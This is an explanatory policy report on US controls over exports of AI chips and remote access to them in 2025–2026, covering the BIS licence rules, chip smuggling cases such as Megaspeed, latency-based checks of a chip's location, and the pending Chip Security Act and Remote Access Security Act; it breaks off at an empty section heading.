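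BIS names two chips that fall within the limits, Nvidia's H200 and the MI325X from its American competitor AMD. The H200's memory moves 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and its memory moves 6,000 gigabytes a second, just under both limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have a TPP of 36,000 or more. BIS appears to have set the limits to fit existing products, as the government did with the 2002 supercomputer limit.

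An exporter who wants the lenient review has to meet several conditions:

- There must be enough of the chip in the United States that exports delay no American order, and making chips for China must not use up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples there before the chips leave, to confirm their speed.
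- The buyer must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.
- The application must list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named countries, or whose ultimate parent company is.
- The sale must not break the existing bans on military end uses and listed buyers.

A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and a company can count its shipments, so officials can check both with some confidence. They have no comparable way to check how a buyer in Shanghai uses the chips after delivery. BIS estimated that the change would add about 100 licence applications a year.

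The volume limit is generous compared with the Diffusion Rule. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the United States, the 50% rule would allow up to 500,000 for China. Those chips would total 7.9 billion TPP, ten times the three-year cap the Diffusion Rule would have set for Switzerland.

The new policy also reversed the usual effect of location for Chinese companies. BIS kept the presumption of refusal for companies headquartered in China that want the same chips outside the country. A Chinese cloud company could therefore apply for H200s in Shanghai on better terms than in Malaysia, although inspectors have found it far easier to visit buyers in Southeast Asia than in China.

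### Five countries added in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricted data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies and added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS described the risk of diversion there as "unacceptable". The Commerce Secretary can add further countries after consulting the State Department or the National Security Council. Commerce also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

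Companies are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. The exemption depends on regular reports, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Morrison Foerster reads the rule as requiring the party sending the chips, not the buyer, to file the reports.

The table shows what an exporter needed at each stage to send H200s, or chips of similar speed, to three kinds of buyer.

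| Rule | Buyer in China | Malaysian company in Malaysia | Japanese company in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Licence, with refusal presumed | No licence | No licence |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Licence, with refusal presumed | Licence, under a national cap, except for small orders | No licence, under an exception |
| January 2026 | Licence, reviewed case by case | No licence in practice | No licence |
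| November 2026 | Licence, reviewed case by case | Licence | No licence |

### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody knows how many controlled chips smugglers have taken to China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They relied on press investigations and other public evidence. The estimate supports the claim that smuggling is substantial, but its range is too wide to show whether smuggling is rising or falling. If the median is right and all the chips were about as fast as an H200, their combined performance was 2.2 billion TPP, nearly three times one country's three-year cap under the Diffusion Rule.

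Court cases give firmer evidence about particular shipments. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three people accused of conspiring to send American AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors said the company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers since 2024, and alleged that at least $510 million worth of them went on to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. They also alleged that the defendants had deceived people who came to check on the machines.

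Other governments have begun to act. The Tom's Hardware article *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

Cases like these show smuggling routes but are weak evidence of the overall rate, because they include only the smuggling that investigators looked for. A regulator choosing which countries to list would want to know what share of shipments to Malaysia goes on to China, and how that compares with the share for, say, the Philippines. Neither figure has been published.

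### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, became the one most associated with chip diversion in 2026, though it has not been convicted of anything. It runs data centres in Southeast Asia and was a large customer of Nvidia. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) gives the main dates, from a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation.

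On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. They now need a licence for anything covered by American export rules, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the notice cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will be involved in diversion, but does not state that they have diverted anything.

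Megaspeed denies claims that it smuggled Nvidia chips. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a December 2025 company statement that BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites within six months and found no violations. Nvidia has said that claims of diversion by Megaspeed were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that the company hired an American law firm in November 2026 to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

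Singapore police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people. American officials have also accused Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

Both sides appeal to the same inspections, which cannot settle the matter. As GAO found in the 1990s, a visit can confirm that machines are where their owner says they are on that day. It cannot account for machines the inspectors never knew about, or show where the others were a month earlier. A full count of the machines, checked against Nvidia's serial numbers, would be much stronger evidence if Nvidia's sales records are complete and someone independent does the counting.

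### Checking a chip's location by timing its replies

Physically counting chips is slow, so engineers have proposed having chips report on themselves. A chip could simply send its internet address, but anyone can make traffic appear to come from somewhere else. It is much harder to fake how long a signal takes to travel. A timing check could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and keeps the matching public key. The secret key should never leave the chip.
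2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends back the signature.
4. The server stops the clock. It checks the signature with the public key, which shows that the reply came from that key and that nobody prepared it in advance.
5. The server calculates the greatest distance the chip could be at, since no signal travels faster than light.

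If the round trip took time t and light travels at speed c, the distance d can be at most ct/2, because the signal has to go both ways. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the reply takes 10 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km away. The nearest Chinese cities, on the island of Hainan, are almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in any Chinese city. Any reply that takes less than about 13 milliseconds rules out those cities.

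If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 4,500 km from the server, which is just far enough to include Beijing. The chip could be in China, or it could be next door to the server on a congested network. A network or a dishonest owner can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a slow reply proves almost nothing about where the chip is, while a fast reply proves that something close to the server answered.

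Chips that are where their owners say they are can easily fail the test, because real signals travel through glass fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond. Bangkok is about 1,430 km from Singapore, so even a straight cable would need 14 milliseconds for the round trip, and a chip in a Bangkok hospital could not reply within 13. Another trusted server in Bangkok would solve this. The system therefore needs servers fairly close to every place where customers legitimately keep chips, and more precision where those places are near a border. Every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 150 km to the possible distance.

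Verifiers could instead assume that signals travel at fibre speed, which would raise the limit in Singapore to nearly 20 milliseconds. But radio links carry signals at close to the speed of light, so the result would no longer follow from physics alone.

Even a perfect result shows only where the key was at the moment of the check, and the check is only as reliable as the protection that keeps the key inside the chip. A chip that never answers may be broken, in storage, on a network with no outside connection, or in another country. The check also does not show who is using the chip or for what purpose, so a chip that answers promptly from Singapore may be training a model for a customer in Shenzhen or helping someone design a weapon.

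### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some kind of check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip had been illegally diverted, as far as existing techniques make that practicable.

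The bill does not specify what kind of mechanism this would be. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips themselves. The last option is the strictest and would have a chip signal its location when it comes online. If Commerce chose company statements, exporters would again rely on what customers tell them.

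Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, since an owner who knows the date can move things beforehand. This seems right, although in the 1990s Commerce did not use its powers to visit at short notice. The requirement also applies only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, so it would not cover a chip already abroad unless the owner moved or sold it openly, which a smuggler would not do.

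In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Both statements could be true, since a company may be able to build a feature and still doubt that it would work well across millions of chips in other people's buildings.

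Nvidia already sells related software called Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, which lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the software could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. Customers run it for their own benefit, so an honest company could use it to find stolen or misplaced servers, but a dishonest company could choose not to run it.

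The bill advanced quickly once Megaspeed became a scandal. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that in July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing protested. According to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed to it on 3 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text released on 8 December would require businesses to track their chips and ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The House had not yet voted.

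### Is location worth controlling?

Supporters of location rules argue that chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects. An eight-chip H200 server weighs about 130 kg, so servers holding 100,000 chips would weigh some 1,600 tonnes, but a large cargo plane could carry them in about fifteen flights. They would be harder to hide after delivery, since the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts once installed, and a building that uses that much electricity is hard to conceal. Inside China, though, the United States has little power to inspect such a building even if it knows the location.

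A better argument is that only a few companies design these chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. The 1990s controls failed largely because buyers could build a fast machine from parts sold everywhere. A buyer who wants H200s today must get them from Nvidia, directly or through intermediaries. The first sale therefore leaves a record, which investigators can follow until the chips reach resellers.

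Sales records do not always show where chips go. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for 18% of its revenue, but said that goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%. The figures differ because companies use Singapore to centralize invoicing. Anyone judging smuggling risk from sales figures would have overestimated the flow of chips into Singapore about ninefold.

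The best reason to care where a chip is located is that some military uses depend partly on possessing it locally. For these uses, location is more than a proxy for danger. Microsoft cut off the Israeli defence ministry's access to some Azure services. An army with its own chips in its own building cannot lose access that way, and it can work on secret data without a supplier keeping a log. A government planning for war with the United States would not want to depend on rented machines in Malaysia.

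A chip's location matters much less for training. A company can train a model in one country, copy the weights and run them in another, so keeping chips out of China does not keep out the models trained on them. Since January 2026 the American government has also been willing to consider H200 exports to China, including to buyers whose data centres it cannot inspect. Anyone who defends the five-country rule on grounds of military possession has to explain why a smuggled H200 in Shanghai is much worse than a licensed one, although the licence does at least limit the quantity and name the buyer.

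The five-country rule mainly burdens local organisations. An American cloud company can keep filling its data centres in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian bank, hospital or university that wants the same chips has to wait for approval from Washington. Some will presumably rent from the American company instead. The exemption treats an American headquarters as a sign that a company is honest, which is plausible for companies with a lot to lose in American courts but far from certain. The people charged in March 2026 included staff of an American server manufacturer.

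Nobody knows how many harmless buyers the rule delays for each dishonest one. As in the invented example of 1,000 customers, the delay is a small burden only if officials can learn enough about applicants to identify the dishonest ones.

The Megaspeed case suggests that licence requirements could sometimes stop suspicious sales. Commerce already suspected the company in 2024, but sales to Singapore needed no licence, so it had no application to refuse. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed on its own initiative in June 2025, seventeen months before the Entity List notice. If the November rule had been in force, each order would have needed approval, and officials could have held one back on suspicion without publicly accusing anyone. This helps only when the government already knows something about the buyer, because a new company with a clean record would look the same to a licensing officer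 as it does to Nvidia.

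## Renting chips abroad and the US rule of November 2026

A licence to ship AI chips to Malaysia covers who receives them, but once the chips are running, people in other countries can use them over the internet. Until November 2026, American export law mostly did not restrict this remote use. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips in any country could rent time on them in Indonesia or Japan, train a model there and download the weights.

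### Why renting was lawful

BIS licenses exports, and it had long held that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley Rein, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. When a customer in Shanghai runs a program on a server in Singapore, the server does not move and the customer receives only results. Similarly, an American company could host a controlled program on its own server and let foreigners use it, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

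A long rental gives a company training an AI model nearly everything a purchase would, because the company needs the chips for only weeks or months and keeps the model's weights afterwards.

Chinese companies noticed soon after the first AI chip controls of October 2022 that they could rent chips they were barred from buying. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a *Financial Times* report about iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that the United States had put on a trade blacklist in 2019. iFlytek could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips, but it could rent them through third parties.

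BIS restricted remote use in a narrow set of cases. In May 2025 it warned that a chip supplier might need a licence if the supplier knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese companies, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Chip suppliers rarely know what a cloud provider's customer will do with a finished model, so the warning probably stopped few rentals.

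### Three rentals that newspapers reported

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported how INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, came to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres then sold 32 racks of 72 chips to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Indosat installed the racks and rented them to INF Tech. The start-up works on AI for finance and health care, and said it did no military research.

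The Tencent rental was larger. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat and a large games business, was using about 15,000 B200 chips, a Blackwell model, at a data centre near Osaka. Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved from marketing services into data centres, was the operator. The American Defense Department had put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, a label Tencent disputes.

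The same newspaper had reported in November that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres owned and run by non-Chinese companies. This had become more common after April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20 to China.

Having a Chinese customer did not make a licence necessary for any of these arrangements. Since October 2023, companies with a Chinese parent had needed permission to buy such chips anywhere in the world, but the buyers here were Indosat, Datasection and other foreign operators. The three reports show that such rentals could be very large, but not how much computing power Chinese companies rented in total, because nobody publishes a list of the rentals.

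### The case for letting Chinese companies rent

Some people in Washington thought the gap worth keeping, for reasons of intelligence, leverage and revenue.

The intelligence argument is that American agencies could learn more about Chinese AI from the billing and technical records of a rental than from a data centre in Inner Mongolia. But an Indonesian operator has no general duty to pass its records to the US government. The operator may also see very little when a customer rents whole machines for years.

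Chinese companies that rent chips abroad can also lose access to them. In a crisis over Taiwan, the United States could press operators in Malaysia to cut off their Chinese customers, whereas chips in Shanghai would keep running. The threat is real for a product that needs chips every day to answer its users, but much weaker for training, because the customer will already have copied the finished weights.

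The revenue argument for allowing rentals is that the rent Chinese companies pay ends up buying American chips, while a company refused those chips will buy from Huawei, the main Chinese competitor, and help it improve. This assumes that Chinese companies choose one or the other. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, they will buy its chips and rent Nvidia's as well, and each rental will add to the total computing power available to China. Most outside estimates in 2025 put Chinese chipmakers' output well below domestic demand, which counts against the revenue argument, at least until output catches up.

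The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting "a path of least resistance" for companies that want to get round the controls on physical chips. A company can rent chips by signing a contract, without having to smuggle heavy servers past customs and keep them hidden.

### What section 744.24 requires

The Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to American AI technology on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI, under an executive order.) Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions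 on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule is 132 pages long and that Commerce used a 2018 law to impose it without first asking for comments. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The part about renting is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence when all of the following are true:

1. It is exporting, re-exporting or transferring within a foreign country an advanced AI chip, a server that contains such chips, or related software or technology.
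2. It has "knowledge" that a data centre will use the item.
3. The data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for certain customers.
4. Those customers have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China.

The restrictions apply to customers whose country is under arms embargo, wherever the data centre is. A data centre in Osaka or Frankfurt can need a licence because of who rents from it. The rule therefore covers the Tencent deal, which the new licence requirement for five countries would have missed because Japan is not among them. Johnson instead describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

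In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness when a company has deliberately avoided finding out. A seller who ships 10,000 chips to a new Malaysian operator with one Chinese tenant therefore takes a legal risk by not asking who the tenant is. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect ownership.

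The words "directly or indirectly" cover intermediaries. If a Singaporean reseller rents the chips and passes them on to a Chinese company, the Chinese company still counts.

Under BIS's regulations, a change in how someone uses an item inside a foreign country can count as a transfer, even if the item stays in the same rack. An operator that bought its chips for Japanese customers therefore needs a licence when it later signs a large Chinese one. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies whether or not the operator took part in the original export, and that a manufacturer cannot avoid the requirement by building the American chips into a foreign-made machine.

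INF Tech's chain of sales shows how this would work. Nvidia and Aivres are both in the United States, so section 744.24 would not apply to the sale between them. Aivres would have needed a licence to ship the racks if it already knew that a Shanghai company would rent them. If Indosat had found its Chinese tenant only later, Indosat would have had to apply for the licence. Under the five-country rule, the shipment to Indonesia would now need a licence whoever the tenant was.

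Officials will consider each application case by case, without a presumption of refusal. A Chinese company's rental can still go ahead if they approve it, but BIS has not published how it will decide.

A data centre that was already giving Chinese companies this much computing power has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. If it fails to do so, it will "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators that want more American chips. Datasection, for example, would presumably want to keep its access to Nvidia's next products. An operator that had bought all the chips it planned to buy, and had a profitable Chinese tenant on a three-year contract, might risk continuing without a licence.

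The wording may reflect doubts about what BIS could do to operators that had acted lawfully. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also contains "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments for Chinese companies. These claims are hard to reconcile with the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014.

### The exemption for recommendation systems

Section 744.24 does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video in a feed or the next product in an online shop. BIS says this is because these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". Companies with large feeds and shops, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, stand to gain most from the exemption. Both also reportedly trained language models in Southeast Asia.

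The exemption depends on actual use, while the rest of the section relies on facts that a supplier can look up or count, such as a head office or a number of chips. Suppose an operator in Malaysia rents 5,000 B200s to ByteDance. The operator needs a licence if ByteDance trains a chatbot on them but not if it trains a video feed, even though the chips, the building and the customer are the same.

The simplest way to check is to ask the customer and put the answer in the contract. An honest company would be bound by its answer, and prosecutors could use a false answer against a dishonest one if they ever learned of it. The due diligence that BIS spells out covers who owns the customer, which does not show whether the customer's software recommends videos.

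An operator could see some of the difference between training a language model and running a recommendation system in power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data. Training a language model keeps thousands of chips calculating in step for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Recommendation systems have traditionally kept enormous tables with an entry for every user and every product. They spend much of their time fetching entries from memory, and they keep retraining on fresh clicks.

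Newer recommendation systems make those traces less useful. In 2025 the Chinese video company Kuaishou described OneRec, which replaces the usual chain of smaller models with one large model that generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. To an operator, training such a system would look much like training a language model, even though the customer was within the exemption. A customer training a language model could therefore claim to be training a recommendation system. Inspecting the code and training data would settle most cases, but operators generally promise not to do that, and a recommendation system is among the most valuable secrets a company like ByteDance has. A later section examines methods for classifying work without reading it.

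Even a customer that used most of its chips as declared would be hard to catch diverting the rest. If a company rents 10,000 B200s for its video feed and the exempt chips do not count towards the limit, it would need to divert only 334 of them (3.3%) to put more than 12,000,000 TPP to other work. Ordinary changes in traffic over a day would hide a diversion that small.

BIS also does not fully defend the judgement about danger behind the exemption. Its list of threats from advanced AI includes weapons development, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation". A video feed will not help to design a missile, but it determines what hundreds of millions of people see. Congress passed a law in 2024 to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or close it, partly because of concern about who controlled the recommendations. Still, the rule is about computing power, and China would not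 need rented Blackwell chips to skew a feed that a Chinese company already runs.

The practical case for the exemption is good. Without it, a Chinese shopping app with customers in Thailand and Brazil would need American permission to keep running on a large cluster near those customers, and officials would have to read the application. BIS has spared a large and mostly harmless group from this process. The drawback is that the people most able to abuse the exemption are also the ones who know what the chips are being used for.

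### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

A B200 can do about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,250 × 16, or 36,000. The limit is therefore 12,000,000 / 36,000, or about 333 chips, which would need 42 of the usual eight-chip servers. At the price Indosat reportedly paid, the chips would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

Dividing the limit by 16 gives the speed of a cluster that sits exactly on it:

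12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. Chips never reach their theoretical peak for long, because they wait for data and for one another, so a reasonable assumption is that they achieve 40% of it. Over a year the cluster would do

7.5 × 10^17 × 3.15 × 10^7 × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations,

or roughly 10^25. That happens to be the amount of training at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

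The table compares the limit with the two rentals whose size is known and with the cluster on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model.

| Cluster | Chips | Combined TPP | Multiple of the limit | 16-bit operations in a year at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the limit | 333 B200s | 12 million | 1 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwells | 83 million | 7 | 6.5 × 10^25 |
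| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | 4.3 × 10^26 |

The INF Tech row is based on the assumption that the chips are B200s. The version in Nvidia's 72-chip racks is slightly faster, with a TPP of about 40,000. If INF Tech's chips were that version, the rental would be nearly 8 times the limit.

Both rentals are so far over the limit that small errors in the reports would not bring them under it. It is less clear how much a company could do while staying under the limit. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took 2.79 million H800 chip-hours. An H800 has the same TPP as an H200, about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would fit under the limit. They would need about 3,700 hours, or five months, to repeat the run if the work divided perfectly among them. V3 came out in December 2024 and was then among the best downloadable models.

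Under the rule, a Chinese company can train a respectable model without a licence, but it cannot get near the frontier quickly. A cluster at the licence-free limit would take about ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Setting the limit well below the level that causes concern leaves room for error. The limit does less against distillation, which takes far fewer operations.

The limit also doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented. TPP measures how fast a cluster could work, but the total computing in a training run is speed multiplied by time. A company that rents 300 B200s for three years needs no licence, while one that rents 400 for a week does, although the first rental supplies more than a hundred times as much computing. BIS may have based the limit on speed because a supplier knows how many chips it is installing but cannot know how long a customer will stay.

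### Counting site by site

The rule counts computing power at a single data centre or across "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as networked facilities that share resources, balance work among themselves and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could get around the rule by putting 300 chips in each of ten neighbouring buildings and connecting them with fibre.

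No mechanism adds up what one customer rents from unconnected operators. Forty-one full servers of B200s total 11.8 million TPP, just under the limit. A Chinese company that rented that much from each of ten such operators would have 3,280 chips and about ten times the limit. Each operator would know only its own contract and could truthfully tell its chip supplier that no large Chinese customer was using the site.

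Training one large model on chips spread over ten countries is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly and long-distance links are slow. Researchers have trained modest models across continents by making these exchanges less frequent, but using a single cluster is still much easier. Other work can be split between countries with almost no loss, such as answering users, running hundreds of small experiments, or having copies of a model write training material for the next one. A company that does this work on chips abroad can use more of its domestic chips for its largest training run.

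A customer that trained a model across ten operators might itself turn them into linked data centres. The operators would have no way of knowing, and without "knowledge" they would not have broken the rule.

The count may also catch operators whose Chinese customers are all small. If twenty Chinese start-ups each rented 24 B200s in the same building in Bangkok, their 480 chips would come to 17.3 million TPP. None of them could train a large model soon, but together they would pass the limit if the rule adds them together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to computing power for "an entity". Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider commenting on the limit and the method of adding up. The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the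 rest. This could bring an honest operator below the limit, and it would give an inspector fewer machines to check.

### Chips inside the United States

The licence requirement in section 744.24 applies only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Nvidia does none of these when it sells chips to a data centre in the United States, so a cloud company in Virginia can rent those chips to a customer in Shanghai without a licence under that section. BIS's introduction describes the control in one place as covering "overseas" data centres and in another as covering data centres "wherever located". The second phrase wrongly suggests that American data centres are included.

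The result looks backwards because Datasection needs a licence to serve Tencent from Osaka, in an allied country, while an American competitor could offer Tencent the same chips from the United States without one. The exemption for American companies in the five-country rule does not extend to section 744.24, so an American company that serves a large Chinese customer from Singapore needs a licence too. It could avoid this by moving the customer's work to its data centres in the United States, and the distance would hardly affect training jobs.

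Someone who favours leaving the gap open could argue that if Chinese companies are going to rent chips somewhere, the US government has more information and control when the machines are in Virginia than when they are in Johor. Investigators can subpoena an operator in the United States, and a court can order it to stop. But American cloud companies have no general duty to check their foreign customers, since the 2023 executive order that set out to create one has been revoked. Until Congress or the Commerce Department creates such a duty, the advantage depends on someone already suspecting the customer.

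### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to close the gap by changing what BIS has the power to license. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the House passed a first Remote Access Security Act in 2024 as part of a package of bills on China, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

The Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access, through the internet or a cloud service, to any item that the export regulations cover (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). BIS would still have to write rules specifying which customers, chips and amounts needed a licence, because the Act itself would not ban any rental.

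| | Section 744.24 | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the licence | Sending chips to a data centre with large Chinese customers, or later putting them to that use | Remote access itself, where BIS chooses to regulate it |
| Chips inside the United States | Outside the rule | Within BIS's power |
| Customers | Those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5 | Foreign persons, as BIS specifies |
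| Position | In force since 19 November 2026 | The House approved it in January 2026 |

The main difference is that section 744.24 controls the chip and the Act would control the service. Because BIS had said for years that the service was not an export, the November rule had to attach its conditions to shipments and transfers. The rule can do little about a chip that never leaves the United States, or one already abroad whose owner has changed nothing. The Act would let BIS tell an operator directly to stop serving a customer. Wiley Rein's lawyers think the November rule "materially narrows" the old position without entirely overturning it, so the legal question that prompted the Act is still open.

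The Senate version has sponsors from both parties, including Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a Washington research institute, supports giving BIS the power but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly and recommends widening the definition. The definition matters because customers can rent computing power in many forms, such as bare machines on which they install everything themselves or a service that trains a model from data they upload. If the law covered only one of these, providers would have a reason to offer Chinese customers the other.

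The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that the Act would probably make it harder for adversaries to develop military equipment and AI, but warns that it would probably also limit US innovation. The warning is most convincing for cloud companies, which would lose customers and have to pay for checks. American developers of AI models might gain, because they compete with foreign tenants for the same scarce chips.

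A broad power could also restrict people it isn't aimed at, because "foreign persons" includes a Kenyan weather service and a Norwegian student. BIS would have to narrow that category with proxies, and would most likely choose its existing headquarters test and computing limit.

### Reactions to the rule

The next day, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

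American analysts paid as much attention to who wrote the rule as to what it contained. According to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, although BIS issued it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. The authorship matters in practice because BIS's licensing officers will have to decide what counts as a linked data centre or a commercial recommender system, and they may not have chosen those terms.

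Lawyers for the industry mostly advised their clients to examine their customers. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026), written after the House vote in January and before the rule, told cloud providers to expect closer scrutiny of foreign users, especially those with possible links to China, and to prepare to verify customers and document individual transactions. Large American cloud companies already have staff for this. A new operator with one building in Johor may have to hire them, which gives it a reason to turn away customers with any Chinese connection, including those the rule does not cover.

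Much of the burden falls on the countries that host the data centres. The Carnegie Endowment describes foreign governments as wary of the Act, which would give Washington sweeping power over a service that crosses borders. The November rule is a more immediate worry for them, because Commerce's penalties for tolerating evasion could include a lower status in the export-control system. Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for moving American AI chips out of the country, but a Chinese tenant who logs in from Shenzhen doesn't need one because the chips stay in Malaysia. To satisfy Washington, Malaysia would have to police a kind of business that its own law permits and that it has encouraged. In 2024 its trade minister welcomed ByteDance's plan to spend about $2 billion on an AI centre there.

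How much the rule slows Chinese developers will depend on how much they relied on rented chips, and no public figure exists for that. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The rule had been in force for two weeks by then, and licence applications for existing rentals were not due until February.

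## Companies judged by who owns them

The remote-access rule depends on where a customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. This location is meant to show which government can give the customer orders, since that government might one day demand something the customer never intended to do. Knowing that a customer's head office is in Beijing does not help a chip supplier predict what the customer will compute.

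### The argument from legal compulsion

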